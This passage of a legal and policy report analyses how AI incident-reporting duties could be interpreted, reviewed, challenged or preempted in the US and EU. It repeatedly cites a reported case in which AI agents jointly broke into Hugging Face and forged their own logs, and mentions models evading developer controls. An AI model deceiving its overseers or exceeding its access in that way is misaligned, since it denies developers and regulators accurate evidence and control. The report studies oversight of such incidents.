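If California's definition applied, a panel could interpret the statute but not rewrite it, so it would have to use the fourth category, which requires no harm but covers only deception that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A useful ruling would explain the baseline for measuring that increase, which would help the next developer much more than merely saying that OpenAI should have reported. The panel could, for example, use the developer's latest published risk assessment as the baseline. If the assessment treated a joint attack with falsified logs as very unlikely and the agents then carried one out, the developer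 would have to report it.

The question would be easier under the FRONTIER Act, which requires loss of control to be reported within 72 hours even if it causes no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, whose author is not a lawyer, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill does not define loss of control clearly enough to confirm this, so a panel would have to decide how far an agent must stray before its developer has lost control of it.

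For each design, suppose officials make the 40 decisions a year described above. The panel takes up five of them a year, one every 73 days, and spends 90 days on each. If it takes its first case on day 73, it will have finished eight cases after two years, with two pending. Forty decisions a year is plausible, since California alleges that OpenAI alone told investigators about more than 80 losses of control.

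**Appeal only by the developer.** Developers appeal five of the ten orders to report each year, and the panel must hear every appeal. If half of these appeals depend on facts specific to one company, such as when its staff learned of the incident, the panel will settle about four general questions in two years, all raised by companies that wanted to report less. The panel can hear the break-in question only if officials first order a report. California's officials thought no report was due, so under this design the panel would never have heard it.

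Under selective review, anyone can petition the panel, and the panel can also take up a case on its own initiative. By taking only cases that raise a general question, it can settle up to eight in two years. If California's statement of 10 August had been a formal decision, and the panel had taken 30 days to select the case and 90 to decide it, the decision would have come on 8 December 2026, 150 days after the break-in began.

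Petitions would work for well-known incidents. For lesser-known ones, the panel would need to see the agency's files, including its decisions that no report was due. A small random sample would probably miss most mistakes. In two years there would be 60 such decisions, six of them wrong. A panel that drew four at random would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a mistake. It would do better to read a one-page summary of all 60 and pick the doubtful ones.

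A developer planning a hacking test could request an advisory ruling on which outcomes it would have to report. The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) issues such rulings. It has 60 days to answer a complete request about a specific activity, takes public comments, and protects anyone who relies on the answer in good faith in a materially identical situation. A developer that has its ruling before the test can report an incident within hours.

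But the ruling covers only the facts in the request. OpenAI probably would not have asked about agents forging their own logs before anyone expected that to happen. A developer that fears the answer may also choose not to ask, which brings back the original problem unless the agency and outside evaluators can request rulings too. New York's administrative procedure law already lets agencies issue binding rulings on how the statutes they enforce apply to specific facts. But a ruling from DIGIT might not bind the Attorney General, so the legislature would have to make it binding by statute.

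| | Appeal only by the developer | Selective review | Advisory rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Developer | Any petitioner, or the panel | Developer, agency or evaluator |
| Decisions in two years | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| General questions settled | About 4 | Up to 8 | Up to 8, but only for matching facts |
| Does it reach the break-in question? | Only if officials order a report | Yes, if someone petitions or the panel sees the file | Yes, if someone asks in advance |
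| Earliest answer | 120 days after the order | 120 days after the decision | 90 days after the request |

Selective review suits this question best because it can cover decisions that pleased the developer, which the developer would have no reason to appeal. Advisory rulings would also help in common situations, such as a routine test in which an agent reaches the internet but doesn't access anyone else's computer.

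### Choices in designing a panel

The selection test should favour questions that are likely to recur, where officials have disagreed or the statute is unclear. A statute could reserve at least two of the five yearly places for decisions that no report was due, to counter the pressure from developers' petitions. Any one member should be able to select a case, as a member can at the safety commission.

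A deadline also needs a default outcome in case the panel misses it. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects developers from slow reviews, but the same default would work badly for reporting, because a decision that no report was due would stand whenever the panel missed its deadline. It would be safer to make the developer file a confidential report when the deadline passes and let the panel finish the case afterwards.

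Legislators must also decide whether an order stays in force during an appeal. A pilot's appeal to the NTSB normally suspends the FAA's order, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the order remains in force and the board must decide within 60 days. The emergency rule is the better model for incident reports, because a late warning may be useless, while an unnecessary one only requires the developer to write a short statement that the public never sees. The developer should also have to keep its logs while a case is pending, because agents' activity records may be the only evidence of deception.

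The panel should publish its legal reasoning in full and redact details that would help an attacker, such as an unfixed flaw. Removing the company's name would achieve less, because so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one was involved.

Technical members of a review panel could judge whether an agent had deceived its developer. By law, at least three of the NTSB's five members must have technical qualifications. Finding independent experts would be harder in AI, where people often move between government, research groups and developers. A panel could exclude members from cases involving a recent employer, or use non-voting technical advisers.

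Further appeal to a court would let the developer challenge the panel's reading of the statute. The FRONTIER Act sends challenges to emergency orders to a single federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Using the same court for reporting disputes would prevent courts in different regions from disagreeing. But a developer who lost before the panel would have standing in federal court and a petitioner who lost might not, so the asymmetry between them would return at the last stage. Giving a public official, such as an attorney general, the right to appeal would reduce this asymmetry.

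### Should an agency or a judge act first?

The choice between agency and court is most urgent when the government wants to stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, a federal judge in Washington, D.C. could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, and no other federal body could suspend it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

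Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after an assessment to warn the department of such a risk. The draft would also require developers to report major safety incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm as large as the threshold. The power could still have applied, because the threshold concerns the risk a model poses, which may be much greater than the harm it has done.

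The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first. A summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too pressing.
2. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
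3. The developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
4. The developer can then go to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and appeal from there.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would instead let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Office of Representative Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

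American safety law has examples of both court approval before an order and review after it. If an OSHA inspector finds workers in imminent danger and the employer won't act, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. A mine inspector from the same department can immediately order everyone out of the dangerous area, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards before an independent commission. Miners' representatives can also challenge a decision to lift the order, which partly corrects the imbalance of letting only operators appeal.

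Anthropic has an obvious interest in its proposal because it had to withdraw two models overnight in June. That episode is also the best argument for involving a judge, since a judge would have required the Commerce Department to show evidence that the reported jailbreak created a risk of mass harm, and Anthropic would have learned which jailbreak officials meant. A judge can hear an urgent request within hours, so the delay might be small if officials have their evidence ready, but even a day's delay could be serious if the evidence is classified or still coming in. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

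A compromise would be to let the Secretary's order take effect at once but lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. In the June dispute, this would have let Anthropic contest the evidence in the first week instead of waiting 18 days for the department to change its mind.

None of this would settle the break-in question, because a judge asked to halt a model decides whether it is dangerous now and would have no reason to rule on whether its developer should have reported an earlier event. Federal courts also cannot issue advisory rulings or take up cases on their own initiative, so the two designs that best address under-reporting require an agency.

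### Constitutional limits on a federal panel

The US Constitution makes it difficult to give such an agency real independence. Under *Arthrex*, the patent case, Congress would have to make the panel's members presidential appointees confirmed by the Senate, or let such an appointee review their rulings. Requiring Senate confirmation for the members would expose the panel to the kind of vacancies that left the safety commission unable to work. A cabinet secretary could review the rulings instead, but if the panel's job is to check the Commerce Department, giving the Commerce Secretary the last word would defeat much of the purpose.

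*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits the penalties a panel could impose. The Supreme Court held that when the SEC seeks a fine for securities fraud, the accused has a right to a jury, so the agency's own judges cannot impose the fine. The Court relied on the similarity between securities fraud and the fraud claims that juries have traditionally decided. In *Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC* (1977), it had allowed the safety commission to impose fines, partly because the workplace duties were new. Failing to file an AI incident report has no obvious counterpart among the claims juries have traditionally decided, so *Atlas Roofing* might apply, though the Court read that case narrowly in *Jarkesy*. A panel could avoid the dispute by ruling only on whether a report was due and leaving any fine to a court. This would change little in California, where the Attorney General must already go to court to obtain penalties.

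The president's power to dismiss officials is the most serious obstacle to independence. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a June 2026 Supreme Court decision as ending removal protections for agency officials. The main removal case before the Court that term, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned an FTC commissioner whom the president had dismissed without cause. Members of a panel that only decides cases could cite *Wiener v. United States* (1958), in which the Court protected a member of a commission that judged war claims, but Congress would be unwise to rely on that precedent when designing a new body. If the president can dismiss members at will, those who rule against a company the White House favours, or for one it dislikes, may soon be dismissed. A judge with life tenure does not face this pressure, which is an advantage of Anthropic's approach.

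States have more freedom to create an independent panel because the appointment and removal rules in these cases, and the federal constitutional right to a jury in civil cases, bind only the federal government. California or New York could create such a panel, subject to its own constitution. Federal investigation boards also face fewer constitutional problems if they only gather evidence and make recommendations. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court distinguished these investigative powers from the power to enforce the law.

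### Could a few early cases fix a bad standard?

A panel that decides eight cases in two years will build its standard from very few facts. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 2006 that judges who make rules while deciding one vivid case may wrongly assume that later cases will resemble it. The Hugging Face break-in is such a case. If a panel ruled that it had to be reported because the agents forged their logs, a later developer could argue that an equally dangerous attack was exempt because its agents hid nothing.

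Companies can also influence which cases produce precedents. Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that parties who appear in court repeatedly can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a favourable rule. A frontier developer could do the same by quietly reporting its worst incidents and appealing only over trivial ones. Singer and colleagues similarly expect California's first choices about how to sort incident information to shape the state's risk management for years.

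The panel could limit the damage by making its decisions bind only the parties unless it designates them as precedent after public comment. A statute could also make precedents expire after three years unless the panel renews them. If the panel designated five decisions a year, it would have to consider up to five renewals each year from the fourth year on, in addition to new cases. Developers would face some uncertainty as each expiry date approached, but less than patent owners have faced, because they would know the date in advance.

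Waiting for more experience would, in practice, let the question be settled without a formal ruling. In 2026, a deputy director's remark at a hearing became the main official answer on the Hugging Face break-in. A panel's first ruling might also have been wrong, but it would have given reasons, and a petitioner could have cited METR's later findings on the forged logs to ask the panel to reconsider.

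## What can delay or overturn an incident rule?

After an incident rule is adopted, courts can suspend or cancel it, legislatures can repeal or postpone it, and federal law can override it if it is a state rule. No lawsuit seeking to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears in press and law-firm coverage up to early December 2026. The nearest threats to these two laws are a bill in Congress and a lawsuit over a different California disclosure law.

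### Court review of agency rules

A company can ask a federal court to set aside an agency's rule on the grounds that the agency lacked the power to make it, skipped a required procedure or failed to explain its choice reasonably. The company usually has six years to sue. The Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that this period starts when the rule first injures the company. A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a reporting rule from 2027, unless Congress had set a shorter limit, as it often does.

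In 2024, the Supreme Court changed how courts decide whether an agency has the power to make a rule. For 40 years, under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so judges now interpret ambiguous statutes themselves. Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, either expressly or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave good reasons.

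Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a rule of vast economic and political significance, as the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had used a little-known part of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal, and the Court thought Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to allow that. A rule that makes a few companies file short reports is unlikely to count as a major question, but one that used an old statute to halt frontier training would be much more likely to be overturned.

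Two rules show how much the wording of an agency's grant of power matters. In 2024 the FTC banned most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, relying on a general rule-making clause from 1914. A Texas court cancelled the ban nationwide 15 days before it was due to take effect. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule on reporting data breaches. Telephone companies argued that the FCC's powers did not reach most personal information, but in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld the rule by two votes to one, relying partly on the FCC's power to regulate "unjust or unreasonable" practices. If a statute had expressly required the FCC to mandate these reports, the companies would have had much less room to challenge the rule.

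Moran's bill has such a clause, which expressly tells the Secretary of Commerce to decide which developers must report. A challenger would have to argue that the Secretary chose badly, which is harder than arguing that the Secretary had no power to choose. But an express grant can also limit what an agency may do. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a rule extending the law to smaller models would fail.

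New York's courts have their own test and are not bound by *Loper Bright*. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's smoking restrictions because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The court gave weight to the legislature's repeated failure to agree on a smoking law. This reasoning would strengthen the argument that DIGIT cannot require near-miss reports, although section 1429 is more specific than the health council's general mandate.

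### Stays and vacatur

A lawsuit does not normally suspend a federal rule, so a company that wants the rule paused has to ask the court for a stay. The court considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm while the case is pending, how a stay would affect others, and whether a stay is in the public interest. The Supreme Court stayed the EPA's coal rule in 2016 before any court had ruled on whether the rule was lawful, and it never took effect. Agencies can also suspend their own rules. The SEC suspended its climate disclosure rule in April 2024, 29 days after adopting it, and stopped defending it in court a year later.

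If the challenger wins, the usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels the rule for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case, but it left open whether its reasoning affects vacatur. Instead of vacating a rule, a court can send it back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency fixes it, if the error looks fixable and cancellation would be disruptive. This would suit an incident rule with a badly explained deadline, because developers would keep reporting while the agency corrected the error.

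Congress can also set the terms of judicial review by statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lawsuit would not automatically suspend an emergency order, and the court would have to set a schedule within ten days. Until the Commerce Secretary issued a final order, a developer could sue only on constitutional grounds.

### Repeal by Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new agency rule by simple majorities in both houses, with no filibuster in the Senate, if the president signs the resolution. Congress normally has 60 days of session to act, and if a rule is issued late in one session, the period restarts in the next. Presidents rarely approve the repeal of their own administration's rules, so Congress mostly uses the Act just after a change of administration. After a repeal, the agency cannot issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes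 it.

In 2017, Congress repealed a wide-ranging FCC privacy order for internet providers, which included an earlier version of the agency's breach reporting rule. When the FCC adopted a narrower rule in 2023, telephone companies argued that the repeal forbade it. The appeals court disagreed because Congress had repealed the whole order, of which breach reporting was only one part.

### Federal pressure on state laws

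Federal law can displace state law if Congress says so, if the two conflict, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. A president's policy preference is not enough. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order under his existing powers. It told the Justice Department to form a task force against state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with such laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

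The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. According to an internal memo, the task force would challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are overridden by existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). But creating the task force did not change any company's obligations (Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*). A state law stays in force until Congress displaces it or the department persuades a court to block it.

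A memo of 13 October, made public on 5 November, merged this group into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its cases against state laws. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the new task force's wider job, which includes coordinating criminal cases over the misuse of AI.

The department's main case so far challenges a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the suit on 24 April. The department argued that the law violates equal protection by forbidding some discrimination while allowing efforts to increase diversity, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not address discrimination.

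*xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) describes two claims that could be adapted to challenge an incident rule. The first is that a state may not regulate development that happens elsewhere. The Supreme Court weakened this kind of claim in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions in other states. The second is that key terms are too vague. SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk" is an obvious target, but it appears in only one of the law's four categories of incident, and its vagueness would not be a good reason to strike down the three clearer ones.

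So far, the federal campaign seems to have worked better as political pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told NPR that his transparency bill died without a vote after the White House sent a one-line memo opposing it (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). Illinois still enacted SB 315 seven months after the order, and in November New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce state AI laws (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

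### Three versions of a preemption clause

Congress could displace state laws, which the executive order cannot do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

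More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly divided between Democrats and Republicans, asked Congress to remove the draft's preemption clause (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the preemption was broad enough to make the bill harmful overall.

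The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this draft, has a narrower clause with no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. General laws such as negligence would still apply. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California could still argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new", but the word "enforce" suggests that Congress had existing laws in mind.

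The clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks. A state could also, therefore, lose the power to enforce a company's existing framework months before the federal duty began.

According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only less stringent state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The rewrite would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed, but it would be difficult to decide which law is stricter. California's reporting duty is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's in both definition and deadline, so the federal law would probably displace it. New York's has the same 72-hour deadline and a narrower definition, but DIGIT may be able to add requirements that the federal law lacks. Congress could avoid years of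 litigation by specifying whether courts should compare whole laws or individual provisions.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply one of three tests to a disclosure law:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws pass.
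- Intermediate scrutiny, often used for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a law that advances it without going much further than necessary.
- The most lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), allows a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if it is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ordered a lower court to block part of a state social media law. That part required large platforms to tell the attorney general twice a year how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and required him to publish the reports. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies reveal their opinions on contested subjects.

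Confidentiality helps a reporting rule survive a legal challenge, but the content of the report matters at least as much as who reads it. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected an investment manager's objection to giving the SEC a confidential list of its holdings, and stressed that the SEC was the only audience. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided three weeks before *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit objected to assessments that California had promised to keep confidential. Those assessments required companies to judge whether their websites could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk.

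| Requirement | Audience | Content | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media moderation reports | Attorney general, then the public | Views on contested categories of speech | Probably unconstitutional |
| Assessments of risks to children | State, in confidence | Judgments about harmful content | Probably unconstitutional |
| List of investment holdings | SEC, in confidence | Facts | Allowed |
| Summaries of AI training data (AB 2013) | Public | Mostly facts | Injunction refused; appealed |
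| SB 53 incident report | State, in confidence | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | None |

The case closest to the frontier AI laws is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the law probably regulates commercial speech because the summaries help customers choose between AI models. The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit and wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that even opponents who expect the company to lose worry that a broad ruling could undermine SB 53, the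 RAISE Act and SB 315.

SB 53's published frameworks and risk assessments would be more vulnerable to such a ruling than its incident reports, which are short, confidential and mostly factual. The fourth category is again the weak point, because a developer must judge whether its model's deception increased catastrophic risk. A form limited to what the model did, which systems it entered and when staff found out would be easier to defend and would give officials better evidence.

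### Postponement and annulment in the European Union

The EU's own legislators caused its longest delay. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including incident reporting under Article 73, were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, largely because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus took effect in late July 2026, days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It left Article 55, the duty on frontier developers, in place.

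A company can also bring an action for annulment against a binding decision by an EU body, normally within two months and ten days. It must show that the body lacked the power to make the decision, broke an essential procedural requirement, infringed EU law or misused its powers. The action does not itself suspend the decision, but a judge can do so if the company has a plausible case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has the balance of interests on its side. Financial loss alone rarely meets the harm condition.

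In September 2023, Amazon obtained a suspension of its duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site. Amazon said the archive would reveal confidential information. The Court of Justice ended the suspension in March 2024, reasoning that the delay could harm the Act's aims for several years. The General Court rejected Amazon's case in November 2025, more than two years after the company filed it.

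A court can also annul a rule because the regulator used the wrong legal instrument. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in individual decisions instead of a delegated act. The court kept the decisions in force for up to a year so that the Commission could redo them properly. The Commission would risk the same result if it imposed numerical incident thresholds without using the right kind of act.

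### What these checks protect, and what they cost

The June export order against Anthropic ended before any judge could examine its legal basis, and that kind of outcome is the best argument for court review. Agencies that expect a lawsuit have a reason to gather evidence and answer objections, and a rule that survives a challenge is harder to dispute afterwards. Free speech law also protects more than companies' secrets, because a state that could make platforms report on "disinformation" could pressure them to adopt its definition of the term.

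There is also a reasonable case for preemption, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on NPR that companies need certainty instead of a "patchwork". On incident reporting, the three state laws are already fairly similar, since they share a definition and differ mainly in deadlines and recipients. A single federal report would still save a company from filing three during an emergency. Congress could provide that benefit without weakening the duty to report or leaving a gap before the federal duty starts.

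| Rule | What happened | Time after adoption | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC ban on non-compete agreements | Court cancelled it | 119 days | FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 |
| FCC privacy order | Congress repealed it | 158 days | Narrower breach rule in 2023, upheld in 2025 |
| EPA coal rule | Supreme Court suspended it | 190 days | Never took effect |
| California social media reports | Appeals court ruled against them | 722 days | State agreed in 2025 not to enforce them |
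| AI Act high-risk duties | EU legislators postponed them | About 25 months | Delayed by 12 or 16 months |

Even an unsuccessful challenge can harm the public by delaying disclosure. Amazon lost its case but avoided publishing the archive for six months. If an incident rule were suspended for that long, a developer could build a new model from start to finish without having to report incidents. A court can limit the harm by suspending only the disputed part, so that a developer who objects to a public summary still has to send the confidential report.

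## What determines how fast a rule becomes authoritative?

Lawsuits and repeals explain some delays, but rules that nobody challenged also took very different amounts of time. The table divides each case into four intervals, from the triggering event to a settled meaning. "None" means no single event prompted the rule. An open interval had started but not ended as of the latest reports. "Not dated" means no public record shows whether or when people agreed on the rule's meaning.

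| Case | Event to proposal | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to application | Application to settled meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | 265 days | 94 days | Open |
| New York RAISE Act | None | 289 days | 378 days | Not begun |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | 153 days | 179 days | Not begun |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None | 1,149 days | 780 days | Open |
| EU data protection regulation | None | 1,554 days | 758 days | 1,805 days to the first ruling on damages |
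| US law on TikTok's sale | None | 50 days | 270 days | Settled 2 days before it applied |
| SEC cyber disclosure rule | None | 504 days | 145 days | 155 days to the first clarification |
| CIRCIA reporting rule | 1,063 days | Open | Not begun | Not begun |
| NIS2 thresholds | None | 112 days | 21 days | Not dated |
| DORA thresholds | None | 268 days | 310 days | Not dated |
| China's cyber incident measures | None | About 21 months | Under 2 months | Not dated |
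| Boeing 737 MAX grounding | 3 days | Same day | Same day | At once |
| Pipeline security directive | 20 days | Same day | 1 day | Not dated |
| Automated driving order | 1,199 days | Same day | Within days | Not dated |
| Nuclear orders after Fukushima | 367 days | Same day | Same day | Not dated |
| Export letter to Anthropic | 3 days or less | Same day | Same day | Never; withdrawn after 18 days |
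| Federal incident practices, October 2026 | 97 days | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | About 2 years | About 4 years | Open | Open |
| *California v. OpenAI* | 128 days | Open | Open | Open |

CIRCIA's 1,063 days run from the attack on Colonial Pipeline to CISA's proposal. Congress used the first 312 of them to pass the statute.

Emergency orders passed through the first three intervals fastest, but few rules of any kind have completed the last one. The grounding order and the TikTok ruling each resolved a yes-or-no question, which left little to interpret. Most incident rules require a judgment about how serious an event is, and adopting them quickly doesn't settle how companies and officials will make that judgment.

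Comparing these cases can suggest causes but can't prove them, because the cases are not a random sample and most differ in several ways at once. Studies of much larger groups of rules help with part of this problem.

### Does procedure slow agencies down?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the 58 significant workplace standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took 93 months on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Only about 39 of those 93 months came after OSHA published a proposal.

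Officials and outside experts blamed the slow pace of OSHA's standards on procedural requirements added since 1980, shifting priorities within the agency, and strict review by the courts. Some steps are slow. OSHA has to show that a standard is feasible in every affected industry, and a survey of current practices takes at least a year to design and get through White House approval. But accumulating procedure does not seem to be the main cause, because the average time a standard took rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

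Legal scholars use the word "ossification" for the theory that courts, Congress and the White House have imposed so many checks that agencies can hardly make rules any more. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, compared rules that the Interior Department proposed before 1976, when most of these checks were new or absent, with rules it proposed from 1976 to 1990. Among the proposals that became rules, the department finished about 90% of the earlier group within a year but only 65% of the later group, which took about two years to reach 90%.

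Rule-making therefore slowed but did not come close to stopping. The department completed 89% of its proposals in the first period and 88% in the second, and it issued over 50% more rules per year. The paper acknowledges that agencies might have avoided proposing controversial rules, which its data would not show.

One comparison within the study suggests that a rule's subject strongly affects how long it takes to finish. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules, although it followed the same basic procedure for both. Endangered species rules often involve difficult science and angry landowners, and AI incident rules have similar problems.

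An earlier study by the same authors, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), covered 14,495 federal rules begun between 1988 and 2006. Most were finished within two years of proposal. Rules that went through White House review tended to finish sooner than comparable rules that did not. Review was linked to extra delay only among the minority of rules that had already taken about 21 months. *In Search of Slowness* speculates that agencies pay more attention to rules the White House will read. That is plausible, but the finding is a correlation and doesn't show that adding a review would speed up any particular rule.

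In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and again found that agencies issue numerous rules despite the procedural constraints. This is mildly encouraging for New York's DIGIT, though the survey relies on leaders' views of their own work.

Administrative law scholar Richard Pierce objected to the Interior Department study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He argued that rulemaking times should be compared with what Congress asked for, and that agencies rarely meet their statutory deadlines. He has a point, because two years can be normal for a rule and still be too long for the danger it addresses.

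The Yackees' studies also mostly measure time from the proposal, so they would leave out the 751 days CISA spent writing one. *Handmaidens of the legislature* measured the time from a new statute to an agency's first draft and found that agencies routinely take years, and sometimes decades, to use a power Congress has given them.

Averages for all rules also understate how long the important ones take. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which favours stronger regulation, calculated in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* that economically significant federal rules took 2.4 years on average over about two decades, and 3.8 years among those finished in 2016. In a separate Regulatory Review analysis of 361 major rules completed by 2014, the 88 with extended comment periods took 1,133 days on average, almost twice as long as the others. Contested rules probably attract both requests for extra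 time and other delays, since a 30-day extension can't account for a gap of well over a year.

### How long courts take

In the year to June 2026, the median civil case in the US federal trial courts took 6.9 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). That figure mostly reflects cases that settle or that a judge dismisses early. The median for civil cases that reached trial was 33.7 months. In the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., the median was 7.1 months for all civil cases and 66.4 months for those that reached trial. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both send disputes over emergency orders to that court. A judge would decide most of them at an expedited hearing, but a dispute that needed a full trial could last far longer than the emergency.

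In the year to September 2025, federal appeals courts took a median of only 9.9 months from the notice of appeal to decide cases on the merits, and 33.9 months from the original filing (U.S. Courts, *Median Time Intervals in Months for Cases Terminated on the Merits*, 2025). At that pace, a federal lawsuit filed in December 2026 would produce an appellate decision in about October 2029. Medians range from 5.8 to 15.9 months across circuits (U.S. Courts, *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*, 2026).

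According to figures published by the EU courts, in 2024 the Court of Justice took on average about 17 months to answer a question from a national court, and the General Court took on average about a year and a half to close a case. A developer that challenged a fine in the General Court and then appealed might therefore wait roughly three years for a final ruling.

These figures measure time from the filing of a case, so they leave out the wait for a suitable dispute to arise, which can be longer.

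### Five years without a ruling on damages

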